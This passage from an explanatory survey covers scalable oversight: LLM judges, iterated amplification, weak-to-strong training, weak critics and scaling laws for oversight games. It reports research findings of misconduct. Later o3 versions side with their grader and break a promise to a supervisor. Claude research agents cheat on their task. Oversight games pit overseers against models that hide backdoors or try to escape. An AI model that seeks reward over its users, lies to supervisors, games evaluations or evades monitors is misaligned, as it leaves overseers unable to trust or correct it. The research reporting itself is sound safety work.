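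For the medical conversations, the form of the label mattered a great deal. The students trained on criteria scored 43, 43 and 38. The same models fine-tuned directly on the merged responses scored 37, 39 and 28, hardly better than with no training. Having GPT-4o judge only whether a response was equivalent to the merged one worked moderately well for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's score dropped from 29 to 18. Training on the physicians' own criteria gave 39, 43 and 40, so the models' criteria were about as good for training as the physicians'.

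Llama reached 34 when it trained on criteria written from the request alone, so more than half of its total gain came without merging.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4o both applied the criteria during training and marked the final test. The test used the physicians' criteria, which makes it harder to pass by flattery, but a student that had learned what GPT-4o tends to accept would still have had an advantage in both training and testing. Jayalath and colleagues guarded against one such habit by penalising responses over 750 tokens, so that students could not gain marks by writing more, but they report no scores from physicians.

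The criteria can also contain the model's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor asks for an admission note about a stroke patient and supplies the findings. One criterion Qwen wrote requires the note to state that the patient has had no chest pain, diabetes or recent falls, none of which the doctor mentioned. A student that invents this history earns a higher reward than one that leaves it out, and a judge that checks the criterion more carefully will only enforce it more strictly.

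As the student improves, its eight responses become more alike, so merging them adds less. By the end of training, the student's merged responses were barely better than its single ones. Jayalath and colleagues identify this as the limit on how far the method can go. A similar loss of variety happens under vote rewards, although in this method the merging model never changes.

### Learning what the grader wants

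Liu and colleagues' student models learned responses that worked on a judge. A model could also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3, using versions saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

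Whenever the grader and the user want the same thing, a model that serves one looks just like a model that serves the other. The researchers therefore created conflicts. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and users or OpenAI's leadership want the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

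$$R(\text{grader for, others against})-R(\text{grader against, others for}).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The first tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions, while their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

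Then they used honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
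| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so it did not learn to lie from them. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

This does not show that longer-thinking judges cause reward-seeking, because Højmark and colleagues did not vary how long any judge thought. They studied a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, although the researchers checked this and other explanations and found that none accounted for the trend.

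The study suggests that a better judge would help only in part. If the judge makes fewer errors, a student has fewer chances to earn reward by letting the user down. But where the verdicts are right, a student that aims to please the judge earns the same reward as one that aims to help the user, so training cannot favour the second. The two students behave differently only when their aims call for different behaviour, for example where the judge has a blind spot or where no judge is present. A student that has learned to think about its judge is also better able to find a blind spot.

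### Keeping the judge in training

Another way to deal with a judge's stable weakness is to keep changing the judge. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained a judge alongside the student. The judge learns to tell good examples written by people from the student's responses. The student's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its response being one of the examples. If the student earns reward with a trick that the examples don't contain, the judge soon learns to treat that trick as a sign that the student wrote the response.

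This judge gives a one-token verdict without reasoning first, and the extra compute goes into retraining it. On four-digit multiplication, where the researchers could check the results, students trained with this judge did as well as students rewarded by an exact checker. On a harder arithmetic puzzle, only the largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, produced students that did as well, and this took 4,000 training steps.

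The researchers then trained a student to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those of leading commercial models. This is better evidence than a model judge's score, because the scientists took no part in the training. But they judged whether the abstracts looked real, and the student had invented the research in them. The reward also uses the human examples as the standard, so an abstract that improved on them would score lower for being different.

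## Can an overseer assembled from weaker parts train a stronger model?

Some plans, programs and arguments are too long or difficult for any single judge to follow and assess. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, a method that assembles an overseer from smaller pieces of work. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the answers into a training label for the hard question.

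In their notation, $H$ is the person, $X$ is the model, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ is the person working with several copies of the model. $X$ learns to predict this team's answers in one pass, then the person works with copies of the improved $X$, and the process repeats. At first $X$ answers at random, so the team can answer only the questions that the person can answer without help. Once $X$ has learned to answer those, the person can use them as subquestions when answering slightly harder questions.

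The loop resembles expert iteration, but the model gets no reward from a game result or answer key. How the person splits questions and combines the parts entirely determines what counts as a good answer. Since a person can't do this for millions of questions, a second model learns to imitate the person's choices and produces the training labels.

### Thirteen steps in one

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model sees a permutation $\sigma$ of 64 items, a rule that sends no two items to the same place. It has to work out where an item ends up after $k$ applications of the rule, for $k$ up to 63.

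Take a smaller permutation that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, and 8 back to 1. Where does 1 end up after 13 steps? The program splits such questions with the rules

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)),\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

The program queries $X$ for the position six steps from 1, and $X$ outputs 4. It then queries $X$ for the position six steps from 4, and $X$ outputs 7. The program looks up the last step from 7 itself and gets 2, which becomes the label. $X$ can compute six steps because it has already trained on labels built from two sets of three steps, and the program can compute three steps by looking up each one.

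The program can answer questions about two or three steps without help. With help from a model that has learned to answer those, it can answer questions about four to seven steps, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. The final student can therefore answer in one pass questions that the first team could not answer at all, which meets the standard for surpassing that team.

| Task | How the program splits a question | Calls to the program |
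|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after many steps of a permutation | Ask about half as many steps, twice | 7,000 |
| Find a variable's value in a chain of definitions | Evaluate the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a point | Find a point on the way to the label, and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route, and ask from there | 24,000 |
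| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

Ordinary training on true answers needed tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification took at worst modestly more training steps and about twice the compute per question. At a minute each, a person would need 400 hours to answer 24,000 calls and about 167,000 hours to answer ten million questions. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more calls than these tasks did.

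The experiment used no outside reward, but it did rely on correct information from outside. The program's rules for splitting questions were right, and when it asked for a basic fact, such as where a single step leads, it always got the true answer. So a network can learn the distant consequences of a correct method without anyone grading its answers. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments provide no evidence on whether people can supply such methods for real problems.

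### What can go wrong between the parts and the whole

Christiano and colleagues give choosing between two designs for a public transport system as an example of a real problem. A person could ask copies of the model to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks. One copy might split the cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and another might estimate construction costs from similar projects. The person would then decide how much each consideration matters. Christiano and colleagues argue that the team needn't be efficient, because the answer from ten copies is still worth learning from if they do only 10% better than one.

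This requires the splitting to end in questions that the current model can answer, and some problems may not split that way. Suppose each helper works for one day and starts out knowing only arithmetic. If a problem needs a mathematical idea that takes a month to learn, it is hard to see how any number of these helpers could solve it, unless they follow instructions that none of them understands. Supporters of the method regard this as a question for experiments. Nie and colleagues' program found a mistake in a long proof by examining smaller and smaller parts of it, which is some evidence that splitting helps current models with checking. But a proof is unusually easy to divide, because what each step depends on is written down.

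Even when a question splits well, small errors can add up. In the permutation task, each answer depends on two answers from the level below. Suppose that each time the student learns a new level, it copies its teacher correctly 99% of the time, and that errors never cancel out. After $d$ levels its accuracy is

$$0.99^{\,2^d-1},$$

which is 73% after five levels and practically zero after ten. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this. The student was always a little less accurate than the team on the same questions, and the team was a little less accurate than the student had been one level down.

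Checks can slow the build-up of errors. In the network task, the program considers two candidates for the first point on a route, confirms that each is next to the start, and keeps the one that seems closer to the goal. This extra compute helps catch errors because the program can look up which points are connected. The person choosing a transport system has fewer such facts to check. A Go program eventually loses games because of its mistakes, but a team that can judge its answers only by its own considered opinion can at best reach the answer it would give after unlimited thought. Supporters accept this limit, and expect people who think for long enough to reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

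Christiano and colleagues also hope that the student will pick up the person's values as well as competence. The main objection is that a system may lack the virtues of its parts. A hundred honest clerks who each add up one column can keep the books for a fraud that none of them can detect. Supporters agree, but make the narrower claim that dangerous aims come from particular pressures in training, so one could start with weak helpers free of such aims and combine them without adding those pressures. Critics doubt that this is possible for hard problems. A team clever enough to solve them might, for example, end up searching for whatever its members will approve, which is the kind of pressure the method is meant to avoid.

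A separate worry is that distillation discards the readable record of subquestions that the slow team leaves. Christiano and colleagues note that the student may solve the task in a totally different way. It can match the team on every tested question and still differ from it elsewhere, much as a payroll program can pay everyone correctly while also sending their bank details to a thief. A perfect copy of a trustworthy team would be trustworthy, but perfect copies are hard to make. Predicting every move a weak chess player will make, for example, is much harder than beating that player. Supporters don't count on perfect copies, and propose that the team, which should always be somewhat more capable than its student, inspect the student's internal workings as well as its answers and look for situations in which it might behave badly. Both tasks are unsolved problems.

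### Learning from a weaker teacher

Iterated amplification tries to keep the overseer slightly ahead of the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the overseer is far behind. At OpenAI, they trained small models on true labels, had them label new examples, and trained much larger models on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result by the *performance gap recovered*,

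$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The large models almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only slightly smaller, but almost nothing when the teacher was tiny. On predicting which chatbot response people prefer, the task closest to overseeing another model, they usually recovered about 10%.

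The ceiling is what the student can do when trained on correct labels. A student that closes the whole gap between its teacher and that ceiling has therefore surpassed its teacher but not its own competence. Burns and colleagues likewise say that the weak labels only have to draw out what the student already knows.

The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that point requires true labels. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers over the teacher's raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. *The Capabilities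 and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions from theory, attributing the student's errors to the quality of its teacher and to training too long on the teacher's labels.

Burns and colleagues also tried training in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. Using two intermediate models improved results on chess considerably. In early tests, the method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

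### More effort from the weaker side

In these experiments the teacher labelled each example once. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) reports an attempt to get more out of weak labels by using compute to improve the training method. Two people first spent seven days tuning earlier methods for a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and recovered 23% of the gap on predicting chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, running their own experiments and sharing their findings, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

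One of their methods, which recovered 78%, queries the student about each pair of responses in several wordings and in both orders. It uses the answers to estimate how likely the weak label is to be wrong, corrects the labels, trains the student, and repeats the estimate with the improved student. Much of the supervision therefore comes from the student's own answers, and the weak teacher's labels are one source of evidence among several.

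The true labels also contributed to the result. The agents never saw them, but after each attempt a server used them to calculate the share of the gap recovered, and the agents could submit as often as they liked. An overseer working on questions that nobody can answer would have no such server. The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it without using the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries.

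Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it improved results by half a point, which is within the noise. The larger model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect a better way of eliciting those preferences would have helped.

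In August 2026, Anthropic ran a later experiment on a much larger model. It had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix failures such as deception and flattery in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on the safety benchmarks. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had full safety training, closed 72%.

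This is good evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one if it can spend enough effort. But Sonnet did not have to judge whether a fix had worked, because benchmarks measured that, much as the rules of Go determine who wins in a search. In the full report, whose main experiments used Opus 4.8 as the researcher on smaller models, Anthropic (2026) gives this as a reason why such work is comparatively safe to automate, since a flawed human judge cannot let errors through. However, a failure that no benchmark measures would go uncorrected. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning. A monitoring model also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts.

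### Advice instead of labels

A weak overseer might do better with an easier task. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's answer without solving the problem or saying whether the answer is right. The comment might just be that a condition is missing or a special case needs checking. The strong model then revises its answer.

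They tested this with 14- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, and critics of 3.8 and 1.7 billion parameters. The benchmarks were difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), tests of following precise instructions (IFEval), and 60 AIME problems. These are the percentages solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts:

| Benchmark | Alone, 1 attempt | With critic, 1 attempt | Alone, 16 attempts | With critic, 16 attempts |
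|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

On AIME, the critic itself solved only 40% of the problems in one attempt. However, its apparent benefit was two extra problems out of 60, which could easily be chance.

The comparison also favours the critic, because each attempt with a critic includes two answers from the strong model. Eight attempts with a critic therefore use as many strong-model answers as 16 without. When that number is equal, the critic still leads clearly on IFEval (88% to 78%) and slightly on GPQA (86% to 84%), but trails on AIME (85% to 87%).

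Even the large gain on IFEval may have little to do with what the critic wrote. Jin and colleagues also had the strong model revise all 16 answers using a single critique. Where possible, they chose one that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the model still solved 88% of the tasks. Rereading its own answer may have been enough, but the paper doesn't test revision without a critique. The critique did matter on GPQA, where the model scored 83% with a bad one and 92% with a good one, but picking the good one required the answer key.

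They then trained strong models to work without the critic. The teacher was a copy of the model that could see the critique, and the student, which could not, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. On IFEval, the student's accuracy with one answer rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, the accuracy of a smaller pair of models started at 38.2%, peaked at 42.7% after six rounds, and fell back to 39.3% after ten.

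This training relied on something other than the weak critic to recognise correct answers, because the researchers kept a critique only if it looked relevant and the revised answer was correct. The method could leave the student with less work than an outside checker alone would, but on this evidence it can't replace the checker. The researchers also didn't compare this student with one trained on the same questions and checks without critiques, so how much the critic contributed remains unclear.

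### How large a gap can an overseer manage?

Such experiments mostly assume that the stronger model is not working against its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied cases where it is. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it, and measured how each side's results changed with the models' general ability. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. From these trends they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher, whose answers people would prefer about 91% of the time:

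| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate makes oversight look better than it is, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In the other games, success falls further as the gap grows. More encouragingly, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did in every game except Backdoor Code. There the opponents gained more, mainly because more capable models produced more working backdoors, though these were no better hidden.

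The estimates already allow the overseer to cross the gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Suppose that the overseer has an advantage of $a$ Elo points in the game against an equally able opponent, that the target is $g$ points more able, and that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. With $n$ equal stages, all of which have to succeed, the chance of success is

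$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(g/n-a)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

If the overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable model and the target is 800 points ahead, the chance that every stage succeeds is 9% with one stage, 25% with two, 33% with four and 27% with eight. Each smaller stage is less likely to fail, but there are more stages that can fail. Engels and colleagues prove that a single stage is best when the overseer has no advantage against an equally capable model, so dividing the gap helps only where overseeing is easier than evading oversight.

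Extra inference compute could help by making the overseer effectively more able or by making the game easier. The study compares models of different ability, so it doesn't measure how many points an hour of thought would add. The games are also simplified. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and their formula treats the stages as independent, although a model that evaded one overseer would become the next overseer.

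### Paying for the thinking once

If a model can reliably learn from its own slower answers, there is a strong economic reason to repeat the process. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out the costs in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Leaving out constant factors, the compute a model uses over its lifetime is about

$$C\approx ND+C_{\text{post-training}}+dNI,$$

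where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens in its initial training, $d$ is the number of answers it gives to users, and $I$ is the number of tokens per answer. His rough figures for a model at the level of GPT-4 are $N=10^{12}$, $D=10^{13}$ and $I=10^3$. At ten billion answers, the cost of answering users equals the cost of initial training.

Suppose the developer then wants every answer to get 100 times as much thought. Doing this for users would take 100 times as much compute as the initial training. Producing ten million training labels (an invented number) with that much thought would take only a tenth as much compute as the initial training. The student would then give the better answers with the original amount of compute per answer, provided that it could learn to give them in one pass, and the compute saved would grow with the number of users.

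Ord suggests that developers could amplify the improved model and distil the result again, as AlphaGo Zero did, and considers this a possible form of recursive self-improvement. He also warns that the gains might level off quickly, each new student might need many more parameters to match its teacher, the rounds might be too slow or too numerous, or the engineering might take years. Extra inference compute also helps most on tasks where someone can check the answer objectively, so repeated rounds may improve models much more in maths and programming than elsewhere.

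By October 2025 the evidence was mixed. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of the earlier o1, which would be one turn of the loop. He also cites a report that xAI spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its initial training, without an obvious jump in ability. He calls this inconclusive, and suspects that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train the largest models. Among smaller published loops, Guan and colleagues' maths model was still improving after four rounds with an answer key, while the R-Zero models, which relied on their own votes, peaked within three.

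Anthropic's August 2026 experiment suggests another way to use inference compute in training. Sonnet spent 60 hours searching for a better way to train Opus, and the winning examples came from simple templates and public datasets rather than long chains of reasoning. A developer can repeat this kind of search with each new model, as long as the benchmarks still measure what the developer wants to improve.
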